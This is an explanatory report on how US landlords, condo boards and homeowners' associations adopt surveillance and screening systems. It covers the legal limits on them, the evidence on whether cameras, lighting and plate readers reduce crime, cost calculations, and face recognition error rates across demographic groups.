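# AI surveillance and screening by landlords, condo boards and homeowners' associations

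## Who decides in private housing, and what the systems do

Landlords, condo boards and homeowners' associations in the United States now use automated systems to help decide who may move in, who may enter and who has broken a rule. Cameras at building entrances match faces, electronic locks record each opening, readers at subdivision gates log passing cars, and screening companies score apartment applicants. In most cases a private party chooses the system, whether a property owner, a management company or a handful of elected neighbors. What residents can do about a system, whether they own or rent, depends a good deal on who chose it.

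The U.S. Census Bureau's *Housing Inventory Estimate* (2026) estimated that there were 46.8 million renter households in the second quarter of 2026. The usual source for associations is an industry body, the Foundation for Community Association Research. Its *2025 U.S. National and State Statistical Review* (2026) estimates that 373,000 associations contain 29.6 million homes and 78.1 million residents, up from 10,000 associations with 2.1 million residents in 1970. Roughly 60 percent are homeowners' associations and most of the rest are condominiums, with a small share of cooperatives, where residents own shares in the company that owns the building. The review also says that associations contain 35.2 percent of US housing, but 29.6 million homes is only about a fifth of the nearly 150 million nationwide. Many condo owners rent out their units, so adding renters to association residents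 would count some people twice.

### Where the power to install a system comes from

A landlord's power comes from owning the building and from the lease. As owner, the landlord can generally put a camera in the lobby or change the lock on the front door. But during a fixed lease term, the landlord generally needs the tenant's agreement to require something of them personally, such as enrolling in facial recognition or installing an app, unless the lease already allows new building rules. Many leases do, and any dispute is then over whether the new rule is reasonable. Once the lease expires, the landlord can offer a new one that includes the requirement.

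The tenant can turn that offer down, but must then leave unless local law gives a right to renew. New York's rent-stabilized tenants, who can renew on the same terms, are in a much stronger position than most. For others, the freedom to move depends partly on money. In 2024, a record 22.7 million renter households, nearly half of the total, spent more than 30 percent of their income on rent and utilities, according to the Harvard Joint Center for Housing Studies. A National Low Income Housing Coalition survey of 3,734 renters in the second half of 2025 found that affordability drove some people to move and stopped others from moving. Complaining to a housing agency or a court costs less than moving, but the landlord must have broken a law. Applicants have the least to bargain with because they have no lease yet, and their protection comes almost entirely from statutes.

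A homeowners' association (HOA) is a private body that sets and enforces rules for a development, and owners join it automatically when they buy. A condo board consists of the elected directors who run a building whose units have separate owners. Both get their powers from governing documents that bind each owner at purchase: the recorded declaration, the bylaws and the rules. The developer records the declaration before selling the first unit, and California's highest court held in *Nahrstedt v. Lakeside Village Condominium Assn* (1994) that recording alone is enough notice to bind later buyers in that state. The board then enforces the declaration, adds its own rules and signs contracts with vendors. The Foundation for Community Association Research estimates that 30 to 40 percent of associations do this without a professional manager or management company.

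An owner who dislikes a system can vote, run for the board, or try to gather enough votes to amend the association's governing documents, but can leave the association only by selling. Tenants who rent a unit inside an association must also follow its rules. They usually cannot vote, so they can only press the unit's owner to do so.

Few declarations mention any of this technology. Mike Schwab, who runs a company that collects HOA information for home buyers, says this about license plate readers in *HOA Surveillance Cameras May Raise New Questions for Home Buyers*, which the realtors' association GAAR republished. According to Schwab, no precedent settles whether an HOA has to disclose its cameras to a buyer, and buyers can often find out about them only by asking. Where a declaration doesn't mention readers, a board that installs them is probably relying on a general power, such as the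 power to maintain and protect the common areas. The board may also need the owners' approval if a court treats its decision as amending the declaration rather than clarifying it. In a Connecticut case about pets, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Alternatives to Public Regulation*, the state's highest court decided that a board resolution only clarified the declaration. An amendment would have required approval from two-thirds of the owners and mortgage lenders.

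### How far courts defer to a board

When an owner sues over a rule, American courts give boards a lot of room, and how much depends on where the rule came from. In *Nahrstedt*, the recorded declaration for a 530-unit complex in Culver City banned dogs and cats. Natore Nahrstedt moved in with three indoor cats, and the association fined her for every month they stayed. The California Supreme Court held that judges should enforce a recorded restriction unless it is wholly arbitrary, violates a fundamental public policy, or burdens the land far more than it benefits it. The owner has to prove this for the development as a whole, so it did not help Nahrstedt that her own cats were quiet. The opinion also describes a Florida decision that holds a board's later rules to a stricter test, requiring them to be reasonable.

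A surveillance system will nearly always be a later decision of the board. The leading California case on such decisions is *Lamden v. La Jolla Shores Clubdominium Homeowners Assn* (1999), in which the California Supreme Court deferred to a board that had treated termite-infested spots instead of fumigating the building. The board had weighed the cost, the trouble of moving residents out and the risk to their health. Under *Lamden*, courts defer if the board investigated reasonably, acted in good faith and with regard for the interests of the association and its members, and stayed within its authority.

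*Lamden* concerned ordinary maintenance decisions, but lower courts have applied it more widely. The National Law Review lists cases on storage space, short-term rentals and owners' building plans. Axelrad (2026) reports in *Homeowner's association board entitled to judicial deference* that a California appeals court applied *Lamden* in December 2025 to a board that had refused an owner's plan for a second dwelling because of traffic and fire safety. None of these decisions was about surveillance, but a California board that compares vendors, takes advice and records its reasons can still expect deference. A board that signs a contract after only a sales presentation has a weaker claim, because deference requires reasonable investigation.

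Deference has other limits. Judges interpret the governing documents themselves, as the California Court of Appeal held in a 2018 dispute over a homeowner's commercial vineyard, so they do not defer to a board on whether the declaration allows a system. Nor do they defer to a board that acts in bad faith. *Lamden* cites a case in which an association gained entry to the home of an elderly man with Hodgkin's disease and ordered him to remove books and papers as a fire hazard. The fire department had found no hazard, the association did not honestly believe there was one, and the jury's verdict for the homeowner stood.

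Boards sometimes say that they have to install cameras to avoid being sued, and this claim has some basis. *Lamden* also recounts an earlier California case in which a woman who had been attacked in her condo could sue the association over poor exterior lighting, because an association can owe residents a landlord's duty of care in the common areas. That duty requires reasonable precautions but does not specify any technology.

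New Jersey's version of the test, the business judgment rule, is less favorable to the owner. In *Committee for a Better Twin Rivers v. Twin Rivers Homeowners' Association* (2007), the New Jersey Supreme Court wrote that a rule is invalid if neither statute nor the governing documents authorize it, or if the association's conduct is fraudulent, self-dealing or unconscionable. A camera contract that is merely unwise would probably survive that test, though one with a director's own company might not.

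### Constitutional limits and public records

The Fourth Amendment, which residents often invoke first when they discover a new camera, restrains government searches and seldom helps against a private owner. Under the state action doctrine, which Chevere-Lugo (2025) sets out in *No State Actor, No Problem*, the Bill of Rights and the Fourteenth Amendment restrict government bodies but not private conduct.

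There are exceptions, but ordinary associations do not easily fit them. In *Fletcher v. Diamondhead Country Club and Property Owners Association* (2014), residents challenged a ban on political yard signs in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi. The association's members made up most of a city's population. The residents argued that the association was a "company town", a private owner that has taken over the work of a municipality. The judge disagreed because the association had a golf course, a marina and an airport but no police, fire department, schools or utilities. The residents also argued that the city and the association were so entwined that they were one body. The judge rejected this too, because the city did not enforce the association's rules and its own ordinance allowed the signs that the association prohibited.

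State constitutions sometimes go further. New Jersey applies its free speech clause to some private property. In *Twin Rivers*, the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled against the residents because the limits on signs were minor and residents could still canvass their neighbors, vote and run for the board. Seven years later, the same court struck down a cooperative's ban on handing out leaflets in the building, in a case brought by a resident who wanted to run for the board, according to Harvard Law School's *New Jersey Supreme Court confirms state constitutions grant of free speech rights* (2014). For cameras, the more useful exception is California's constitutional right of privacy, which the state's courts apply to private parties.

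Public records laws have the same gap, because an association is not a public agency. A journalist or a tenant cannot file a request for its camera contract or search logs. The Intercept's *License Plate Surveillance, Courtesy of Your Homeowners Association* (2023) describes a case in Lakeway, Texas, where an HOA and the police chief agreed in January 2021 to install eight plate readers, some of them covering public roads. The mayor told a surprised city council about them in June. Reporters still obtained some of the vendor's emails through a records request, because the vendor had been writing to the police. Residents elsewhere can try the same kind of request when a police department is a partner. State law also often gives owners, but generally not tenants, a separate right to inspect their association's contracts and minutes.

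Public housing differs because the landlord is the government. About 3,300 public housing agencies own and run apartments for low-income households with money from HUD, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development. Most are city, county or state bodies created under state law, according to *Rental Housing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress. The Fourth Amendment therefore applies to their searches and due process to their evictions, and their contracts are normally open to public records requests. A lobby camera is still not unlawful in itself, and GAO found that HUD has given the agencies little specific direction on face recognition. Moving is also harder for public housing tenants because the subsidy usually stays with the apartment. A private landlord does not normally become a government body by accepting a housing voucher,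 a public subsidy that pays part of a tenant's rent.

### Two federal statutes that do reach private housing

The Fair Housing Act (FHA) prohibits discrimination in the sale, rental or financing of housing on the basis of race, color, religion, sex, national origin, familial status or disability. HUD investigates complaints, and the Justice Department can sue. The act applies to private landlords and associations as well as public agencies. It most clearly covers intentional discrimination. Claims that a neutral rule has unequal effects depend on the disparate impact test. In July 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss a discrimination suit against a Florida HOA accused of creating a hostile environment for an Orthodox Jewish household, according to First Liberty Institute's *Federal Court Clears Path for Lawsuit Against Florida HOA* (2025), a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers.

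The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) covers consumer reports, including those landlords buy on applicants. According to GAO, anyone who obtains a report needs a permissible purpose, and the company that compiles it must follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy". A landlord who takes adverse action (a denial or worse terms based at least partly on the report) must tell the applicant, who can then dispute errors. The Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau enforce the act. It generally does not cover records from a landlord's own locks and cameras, so a tenant usually has no FCRA right to correct a door log.

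### The systems

Use of these systems is harder to count than the number of people living in the housing. GAO interviewed ten public housing agencies, picked partly for their use of face recognition, and warned against generalizing from them. In 2023, The Intercept counted more than 200 HOAs that had bought license plate readers from Flock Safety, the best-known vendor. Flock now claims more than 6,000 communities, a figure GAAR repeats, but those communities are not necessarily HOAs.

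**Face recognition** software compares a face in an image with stored faces to confirm or find a person's identity. For residents, it compares a live camera image with their stored photographs. It turns each face into a set of numbers and reports a match if the similarity between two sets passes a threshold. At an entrance, the lock usually acts on the result with no person involved. The software can also alert a guard when a face matches someone on a list of banned visitors.

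**Smart locks** read a fob, a code or a phone signal, and **sensors** detect motion, noise or leaking water. The lock opens or stays shut, and the system logs the time and the credential. A manager may not look at that log until months later, when there is a dispute about a guest or about who lives in the unit.

**Tenant screening reports** are files on rental applicants that screening companies sell to landlords. They draw on credit history, criminal and eviction records, and proof of income, and often include a score or a recommendation. The landlord formally makes the decision, but staff in a busy leasing office may simply follow the recommendation.

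**License plate readers** photograph passing vehicles and turn the images into searchable records of vehicle, time and place. Flock's readers also record make, color and details such as bumper stickers and roof racks. Board members or a manager may search the records, and the police may too if the association shares them. The police can also receive an alert when a reader detects a plate on one of their lists.

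**Doorbell cameras** record video, and usually sound, when something moves in front of them. They send a clip to a phone, sometimes with a label such as "person" or "package", and some models can identify familiar faces by name. An individual resident usually buys the camera and chooses whether to share a clip with a neighbor, the board or the police.

**Automated enforcement** systems use images of the property and a list of the association's rules to flag violations, such as long grass or a trash can still at the curb after the deadline. According to Schwab in the GAAR article, some systems generate the violation notice as soon as they detect a problem. Whether a manager looks at the picture before the notice goes out depends on how the association has set up the system.

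Vendors sell most of these products as AI, whether they use machine learning or only filter applicants by rules that somebody wrote. In machine learning, the software works out its own rule from examples. A screening company might give it the records of past tenants, including whether each one paid the rent, and the software would find the weights that best predict payment. A filter might reject anyone with an eviction filing in the past five years or an income below three times the rent, which a spreadsheet could also do. According to GAO, some screening tools use machine learning, so a landlord has to ask which kind a vendor is offering.

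A board or landlord can ask the vendor whether the system's rule can be put in writing. If it can, they can read it, decide whether it is fair and explain it to the person it affects. If it cannot, they need to know what data the vendor trained the model on, what it predicts and how often it is wrong for people like their residents. Many products combine written rules and trained models. A plate reader, for example, uses machine learning to read the characters, then looks up the result in a list. When it flags the wrong car, the software may have misread a letter or the list may be out of date, and a better model would fix only the misreading.

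## Deciding whether surveillance is justified

A board or landlord has to decide whether the property needs a surveillance system before comparing products. A sensible order is to name the problem, count the incidents, list cheaper measures, estimate the system's effect, work out its full cost, consult residents, vote, and set a date for reviewing the decision. A landlord can skip the vote. American law rarely requires a private owner to take these steps, but they help a California board earn deference from the courts under *Lamden*.

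### Naming the problem and counting incidents

"Security" is too broad a problem to judge a surveillance system by. Package thefts from a lobby, car thefts from a garage and strangers sleeping in a stairwell need different measures. A license plate reader at the gate, for example, does little about a thief who arrives on foot.

The count of incidents should cover at least two or three years and list the date, hour, place and loss for each, drawing on police reports, insurance claims and the manager's log. Residents' impressions are a poor substitute. Ramsey writes in *Installing License Plate Readers in HOAs*, an article on a trade association's website, that vendors see associations as a prime market because some owners fear burglaries and car break-ins that police seem to neglect. Nationally, however, those offenses fell 7.2 percent in the first half of 2018.

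Small counts also vary by chance. If a building averages 12 thefts a year and nothing changes, the yearly count will still be anywhere from 6 to 19 in about 19 years out of 20, assuming the thefts are unrelated. A board that buys cameras after a year with 18 thefts will probably see fewer the next year whether or not the cameras work.

### Cheaper measures and the European necessity test

In Europe, the law requires looking for milder measures. The leading case began in Bucharest, where the co-owners of an apartment block voted in April 2016 to install three cameras to cover the front of the building, the ground-floor hallway and the elevator. Vandals had repeatedly damaged the elevator, and there had been burglaries and thefts in several apartments and the common areas. One owner, TK, objected and sued to have the cameras removed.

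The Romanian court asked for guidance on EU data protection law. In *TK v Asociația de Proprietari bloc M5A-ScaraA* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union answered that an association can film the common areas without each resident's consent if it meets three conditions:

- It has a legitimate interest, such as protecting people and property, that is real at the time and not hypothetical. It does not have to wait for a crime.
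- The filming is necessary, meaning that less intrusive measures could not reasonably achieve the same purpose as effectively.
- The residents' rights do not outweigh the interest. This depends partly on how sensitive the recordings are and how many people can see them.

On necessity, the judges noted that the association had first tried an intercom and magnetic card entry, which had not stopped the crimes. They said an association must also consider whether the cameras could run only at night or outside working hours, and whether to block or blur areas it does not need to film. They left the final decision to the Romanian court. The General Data Protection Regulation has since replaced the directive they applied, but it keeps the same three conditions.

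A landlord with a real problem can still fail to meet the third condition. Swedish law requires landlords to end disturbances in their buildings, and one housing company installed a camera to deal with a long-running disturbance. But the camera filmed every resident on the way to and from home, which counted heavily against the company, according to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Sweden*.

American boards generally face no such test, but they can ask the same questions. A closer that makes the front door latch, a deadlock, a locked package room and a brighter lamp over the bike rack all cost little and record nobody. There is some evidence that ordinary hardware prevents burglary. *Domestic burglary drop and the security hypothesis* (Tseloni, Farrell and colleagues, 2017) used two decades of crime survey data from England and Wales and concluded that better household security probably helped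 cause the fall in burglary there. Survey data cannot fully separate the effect of locks from other differences between households that buy them and those that don't.

### What cameras and lighting do to crime

*CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019), the largest review of camera research, pooled 76 studies that each compared crime before and after installation in a watched area and an unwatched one. The average reduction was 13 percent, as SecurityWorldMarket's *CCTV can be effective in more settings than previously thought* (2018) reported when the results first came out.

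*Video Surveillance of Public Places*, a POP Center guide for police, reports that the effect on crime varied by location and by whether anyone monitored the cameras. The largest and most consistent reductions were in parking lots and garages, and residential areas also saw significant ones. Actively monitored systems reduced crime, while passive systems showed no reduction. The 13 percent average is therefore probably too high for a typical lobby camera, which records to a disk or the cloud with nobody watching.

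The review also applies only loosely to a single building. It included only studies of areas with at least 20 crimes before installation, and a building with 12 thefts a year would need almost two years of records to reach that number. Of the 76 studies, 34 came from the UK and 24 from the US, according to the British College of Policing's *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)*. 3ie, a group that appraises research reviews, gives Piza and colleagues' review a "low" confidence rating in its evidence map.

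Cameras can also push crime into areas they don't cover. Only 6 of 50 studies in the review found displacement, and 15 found that nearby areas benefited too. But *Crime and Video Surveillance* found that when crime in Ecuador fell 12 percent overall, it decreased on watched blocks and some of it moved to unwatched ones. In an apartment building, thieves might move from the lobby to the storage room.

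Lighting has been tested in a randomized trial in housing, while cameras mostly have not. In *Reducing Crime Through Environmental Design*, Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues (2019) worked with New York City on 80 public housing developments that the police had picked for high crime and poor lighting. They paired similar developments, chose one of each pair at random to receive temporary light towers for six months in 2016, and randomized how many towers each chosen development got.

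In a simple comparison, serious outdoor crime at night was 12 percent lower in lit developments than in unlit ones, but the standard error was 19 points, so the difference could easily have been chance. The trial's main result comes from comparing developments that received more light with those that received less. With the average amount of added light, crime fell 59 percent on the grounds and 36 percent when the researchers included the surrounding two blocks. Chalfin and colleagues reported in the published version that arrests also fell, which suggests that the lights deterred people and didn't just help police catch them.

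A landlord who installs a new lamp is unlikely to see the same 36 percent drop in serious outdoor crime at night, because the towers were extremely bright and nearly three-quarters of those crimes were robberies and assaults. Only about 11 percent of serious crime in these developments happened outdoors at night, so the towers reduced serious crime overall by about 4 percent.

### Plate readers, doorbells and face recognition

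The best study of fixed license plate readers is a 2026 working paper by the criminologists Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, who describe it in City Journal. They compared 216 police agencies that had switched on readers with about 1,800 control agencies. Vehicle theft fell about 11 percent relative to the controls in the following year. Other property crime did not fall as much, which makes a general decline in crime a less likely explanation. Arrests rose about 16 percent relative to thefts, but that rise began before the readers were switched on, because departments often buy them during a wider push against car theft. That push could also explain some of the drop in theft.

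These agencies police whole towns and have officers who can respond to an alert, while a gated subdivision has a few readers and no officers. Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026) also found that the effect was concentrated in places that already had the most vehicle theft. A subdivision that loses one car every two years should therefore expect very little effect. Flock supplied the installation data for the study but did not fund the research.

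Atlantic City somewhat resembles a gated community because it is on a barrier island and its police put license plate readers on every route in and out. *An Evaluation of a Major Expansion in Automated License Plate Reader Technology* (Shjarback and Sarkos, 2025) found lower vehicle theft, property crime and shootings afterward, but no reduction in violent crime overall. The study compared trends before and after installation, so some other change in the city could have caused the differences.

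The evidence that doorbell cameras reduce crime is weak. Amazon's Ring claimed that its doorbells had cut burglaries by 55 percent in Wilshire Park, a Los Angeles neighborhood where it had installed about 40. MIT Technology Review's *Video doorbell firm Ring says its devices slash crime* (2018) checked public data for the three police districts involved and found that burglaries there had risen. The article also described a test in West Valley City, Utah, in which about a tenth of the 764 homes in one area received doorbells. Burglaries fell 41 percent there and 50 percent in the neighboring area without them. Both tests were too small to settle the question. Undark's *Do Video Doorbells Really Help to Deter Crime?* (2023) reported that a later MIT Media Lab paper found no impact on crime in Los Angeles.

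The evidence that face recognition improves safety is mainly opinion. All ten public housing agencies that GAO interviewed said it can enhance safety, but the interviews did not measure crime. Even software that rarely misidentifies people might not prevent any crime. Smart locks have no comparable trial either. A board could reasonably assume that a smart lock keeps out intruders about as well as a good ordinary lock, and then ask what its record of entries adds.

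### How vendors count the crimes they solve

Vendors usually advertise crimes solved, not crimes prevented. Flock Safety's *How Effective Is Flock?* (2026) estimates that the company's products assisted in 20 percent of the cases that police closed in the places it serves. Flock surveyed its police customers and used answers from 307 agencies that estimated their own percentage. It then weighted each answer by the agency's actual crime and clearance figures and extended the result to all its customers. For example, if an agency closed 500 cases and guessed 20 percent, Flock would count about 100 assisted cases.

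The weighting stops small towns from counting as much as big cities, but the percentages are still guesses by customers who chose the product. The survey also did not establish how many of these cases police would have closed anyway. Twenty percent of closed cases is a small share of all reported crimes. Police close about 9 percent of vehicle thefts, so if the estimate held for that crime, Flock would have assisted in under 2 percent of reported vehicle thefts.

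Flock's larger figure, a million investigations supported in 2025, also counts help to neighboring departments and cases where officers merely searched the system. The company describes such figures as "directional estimates rather than audited totals". An earlier Flock study claimed that the company helped solve 10 percent of reported crime in the United States. In 404 Media's *Let's Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*, Johnny Nhan, an academic who oversaw that study, later said that he would have done it very differently and that police data were "too varied and incomplete" for meaningful statistics.

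Recovery figures have a similar weakness. In Flock's survey, 42 percent of agencies said the company was involved in recovering at least half of their stolen vehicles. Mourtgos and Adams found that license plate readers did not detectably speed up the return of stolen vehicles overall, although the typical recovery came about six hours sooner.

Clearance rates can mislead too. In South Dakota, vehicle thefts fell 27 percent in 2025 while arrests hardly changed, and the clearance rate rose from 12 to 16 percent, according to figures in KORN Radio's *License plate imaging helps solve theft cases*. The police looked more effective mainly because there were fewer thefts. A board should ask a vendor for yearly theft counts from similar communities that bought the system, including those that canceled, and from similar communities that never bought it.

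### What an avoided theft costs

Suppose a building has 12 thefts a year and a camera system would cost $12,000 a year. If the cameras reduce theft by 13 percent, they prevent about 1.6 thefts a year, at roughly $7,700 each. The theft counts and costs in the table are illustrative. The percentages come from the research above, except for the 51 percent, which is the average reduction for parking facilities in an older review of 44 studies, also covered in the POP Center's summary.

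| Measure and assumptions | Thefts avoided a year | Cost per theft avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, 12 thefts, 13% reduction, $12,000 | 1.6 | $7,700 |
| Same cameras, 3 thefts a year | 0.4 | $30,800 |
| Same cameras, all 12 thefts in the garage, 51% reduction | 6.1 | $2,000 |
| Same cameras, unmonitored, no reduction | 0 | No benefit to divide by |
| Lighting, 4 of the 12 thefts outdoors at night, 36% reduction, $3,000 | 1.4 | $2,100 |
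| Same lighting, 12% reduction | 0.5 | $6,250 |

The number and location of thefts are likely to change the answer more than the choice of vendor. Lighting does better than cameras here even on the trial's weaker estimate, but only because a third of the thefts happen outdoors at night. It would not prevent packages from being stolen from the lobby during the day. No study estimates the percentage of those thefts that a better lobby lock would prevent, but the board can calculate the break-even point. At $1,500 a year, the lock beats the cameras in the first row if it prevents more than one theft every five years.

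Whether $7,700 is too much depends on the type of crime. Chalfin and colleagues used survey estimates of what people would pay to avoid a crime, in 2016 dollars: $4,630 for a larceny, $19,678 for a vehicle theft and $40,514 for a burglary. By those values, the cameras cost too much to prevent package theft but would be worth buying to prevent burglary, if they reduce it by 13 percent.

The annual cost should include subscriptions, repairs, legal advice, staff time spent finding footage, and installation spread over the equipment's life. A vendor's price may cover only one of these. Ramsey quotes an old offer of $45 a month per camera, which covered software for cameras the association already owned.

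### The case for adoption

The cost per theft leaves out several things residents may reasonably want, including relief from fear. In a city survey that Chalfin and colleagues cite, 21 percent of New York public housing residents felt safe walking around their neighborhood at night, compared with 50 percent during the day. Someone who stops using the laundry room after dark is worse off even if no crime ever happens there. Cameras may reduce that fear, but so may lights. In a survey reported in the University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Reducing Crime Through Environmental Design*, two-thirds of residents viewed the new lights favorably.

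The strongest argument for a camera is probably that it can provide evidence after an incident, even if it deters no one. WBUR (2025) reported that research shows private cameras often help police investigate and solve crimes. In Greater Manchester, officers often ask residents for doorbell footage and use it as evidence or in public appeals, according to the BBC's *Video doorbells*. It is less clear how often footage leads to an arrest. Reason cites reporting in which 13 police agencies credited Ring videos with arrests, while Phoenix, Miami and Kansas City could not say how many arrests the videos had led to. A board can ask the local police how often they requested footage from nearby buildings last year and what came of it.

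Insurance may offset some of the cost. Many insurers give homeowners 2 to 5 percent off for an alarm with an outdoor siren and 5 to 15 percent off for one that a monitoring center watches, according to Consumers' Checkbook. These discounts are for alarms on individual policies, so an association should ask its own insurer for a written answer about cameras. It should also ask whether the policy covers misuse of the recordings. Albert Gidari, a privacy specialist at Stanford, warned Ramsey that the HOA usually ends up liable when someone misuses license plate data.

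### Consulting, voting and reviewing

Before the board signs anything, residents need to see the incident count, the measures already tried, the yearly cost per home and the names or roles of the people who could view recordings. Without this information, they can't give a useful opinion. Tenants in an association should receive the same notice as owners, since the cameras film them too. Asking residents to choose between options, such as cameras or new lights, helps because a yes-or-no question about safety tends to get a yes.

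The motion should specify the problem, the system, its permitted uses and the total cost, and the minutes should record why the board rejected the alternatives. If the system includes license plate readers, the motion should also specify whether outsiders, including police, may search the data. Owners who lose the vote can still try to recall the board.

The same motion should set a review date early enough for the board to cancel before the contract renews. The board will learn little from the theft count by then, because a building with 12 thefts a year would need more than 70 years of records from before installation, and as many from after, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 13 percent reduction. The board can learn more from a log of every time someone looked at footage, the reason, and whether it helped identify anyone or settle a claim. It should decide at the outset how many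 useful results would justify another year. If the system falls short, it should switch off unless the board votes again to keep it.

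## Using face recognition at the building entrance

Some apartment buildings now use face recognition instead of keys to let residents in. Guerrero (2026), in *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition*, reports that scores of buildings in New York City, most of them upscale, advertise the technology. On the listings site StreetEasy, listings for 182 apartments rented since 2021 promoted it as a security feature. Nobody knows how many buildings use it because owners do not have to register it with the city.

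There is little evidence that face recognition at the entrance reduces crime, so an owner considering it is mostly weighing convenience, and perhaps some extra control over who comes in, against errors, loss of privacy and legal risk.

### From the photograph to the open door

A resident first enrolls by posing for a photograph in the management office or uploading one through an app. The software finds the face, straightens it and runs it through a neural network, which turns it into a list of numbers called a template. The system stores the template with the resident's name and apartment.

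When someone comes to the door, the camera takes a new picture and the software makes a template from it. The software compares the new template with a stored one and produces a similarity score. If the score reaches a set threshold, the lock opens. Otherwise, the person has to try again or get in some other way. The system can log the time, the name it matched and sometimes the picture.

The owner chooses the match threshold, although many owners probably leave it where the vendor set it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that runs the main public tests of face recognition, warns in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) that similarity scores are not probabilities, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90 percent chance of a match. Each developer has its own scale, which can change between versions, so an owner should ask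 the vendor to recheck the threshold after every major update.

The software can make two kinds of error. A **false non-match** is a failure to recognize someone who is enrolled, and a **false match** is accepting the wrong person as someone enrolled. How often each happens depends partly on what the system has to do:

- **Checking one claimed identity.** The resident taps a fob or enters an apartment number, and the software compares the face with that person's template only.
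- **Searching everyone enrolled.** The resident shows only a face, and the software looks for it among all the stored templates. Hands-free entry works this way. It is harder, because a stranger's face has to score below the threshold against every resident and not just one.
- **Watching for banned people.** The software compares everyone who passes with a list of people the owner wants to keep out.

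When face recognition opens a door for residents, most people who face the camera are enrolled, and the usual mistake is failing to recognize a resident, who then has to try again. When the system checks for banned people, almost no one who passes is on the list, so a false match usually means that a guard stops an innocent person. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and its system produced thousands of false matches. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission banned the company from using the technology for five years.

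### A building with 1,000 residents

Suppose a building has 1,000 enrolled residents who make 3,000 entries a day, and the software compares each face with those of all 1,000 residents. If the false non-match rate is 1 percent, 30 entries a day fail on the first try.

Many of those residents will get in on a second attempt, but the failures may not be spread evenly. Residents in this building average three entries a day, so all 30 daily failures could come from ten people whom the software never recognizes. The average would still be 1 percent if the failures were spread across all residents.

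Suppose the false match rate is one in a million per comparison. A stranger's face goes through 1,000 comparisons, so the chance of at least one match is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000, or about 0.1 percent. At ten times that false match rate, the chance is about 1 percent. If entry also required a fob, a stranger with a stolen fob would go through only one comparison and have a one-in-a-million chance of matching.

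Raising the threshold keeps out more strangers but also rejects more residents. The false non-match rates in this table are illustrative, because the exact trade-off differs between algorithms.

| Threshold | False match rate per comparison | False non-match rate | Failed entries a day | A stranger's chance of getting in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 1 in 100,000 | 0.7% | 21 | 1% |
| Middle | 1 in 1 million | 1% | 30 | 0.1% |
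| Higher | 1 in 10 million | 1.5% | 45 | 0.01% |

Even at the lowest threshold, the system rejects 99 of 100 strangers. Few intruders would try the camera, since walking in behind a resident is much easier. For most buildings, failures to recognize residents probably matter more than strangers the system lets in by mistake.

The same calculation gives a worse result for a list of banned people. If the list has 50 names and 3,000 people pass the camera each day, a false match rate of one in a million produces about one false alarm a week. If someone on the list turns up once a month, the guard will get four or five false alarms for every real one. A resident who looks like a banned visitor could set off most of them.

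The calculation assumes that the software compares a face with each template separately. According to NIST, some products search in other ways, and some of those keep the rate of false alarms steady as enrollment grows. An owner should ask for results from searches of about as many people as the building would enroll, as well as the one-to-one rate.

### How accurate current software is

The 1 percent in the example is realistic for an ordinary product. NIST tests developers' algorithms on photographs that the developers do not have. In March 2026, an Iris ID algorithm ranked 112th out of more than 350 submitted in a test on border-crossing photographs. Its false non-match rate was 1.08 percent at a false match rate of one in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

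The best software does better on police mugshots, according to the vendor Neurotechnology's October 2026 summary of NIST's results. At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, the lowest false non-match rate was 0.20 percent and the median developer's was 0.44 percent. In the example building, those rates would mean 6 and 13 failed entries a day. But mugshots are usually better pictures than a door camera takes, and at this false match rate a stranger would have a 1 percent chance of getting in.

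Patrick Grother, a NIST scientist, says in *Face Recognition* (2026) that a search will succeed every time if the algorithm is recent and among the best, the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old and the new image is good enough. He makes exceptions for twins, covered faces and deliberate attacks, among other things.

Accuracy depends heavily on the age of the software. In one of Grother's examples, two algorithms from 2014 failed to match photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, while algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched them easily. A building that never updates its system will fall behind in the same way, so the contract should include new versions of the algorithm.

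Some of the remaining hard cases are common in apartment buildings:

- **Children.** Grother shows results for a 2024 algorithm that searched 1.6 million people for travelers first photographed in their early teens. Ten years later, it missed 15.5 percent of the women and 22.3 percent of the men. Families should be able to update a child's photograph often.
- **Relatives.** Identical twins make up about 0.7 percent of the US population, and the software often cannot tell them apart. If both live in the building, the door opens for the right household but the log may name the wrong twin. That matters if a manager later uses the log to show who was home.
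- **Injuries.** A resident who comes home from the hospital with a bandaged or swollen face may need another way in.

The false match rate also doesn't count deliberate attempts to fool the camera. Anyone can copy a resident's picture from social media and hold it up to the lens. Many products try to detect this, and an owner can run a simple test before buying by showing the camera a photograph on a phone.

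### Differences by race, sex and age

In 2019 NIST published a study of how error rates vary with sex, age, and race or country of birth. Guerrero reports its best-known finding, that many algorithms were 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify people who were not white. Those large differences were in false matches, which at an entrance let a stranger in. A resident is kept out when the system fails to match them, called a false non-match, so the finding does not mean that doors will lock out Black residents up to 100 times as often, as people often assume.

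According to NIST's 2025 slides, leading face recognition algorithms are very accurate but generally still make errors at uneven rates across demographic groups. False matches are more common for Asian and African faces, and for women, the old and the very young, though there are exceptions. Rates of false non-matches differ much less.

The gap depends heavily on the product. In one result from the slides, false matches were about 200 times as common for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. The database held more than three times as many East Asian women, but that explains only a small part of the difference. In another result, no group's false match rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

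The slides also give false match rates for groups defined by sex, age and origin together. NIST set an algorithm from the developer Innovatrics to a nominal false match rate of 3 in 100,000 and compared photographs of different people from the same group. The algorithm falsely matched Polish men aged 20 to 35 about once in 16,000 comparisons. The rate was about 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or younger and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65.

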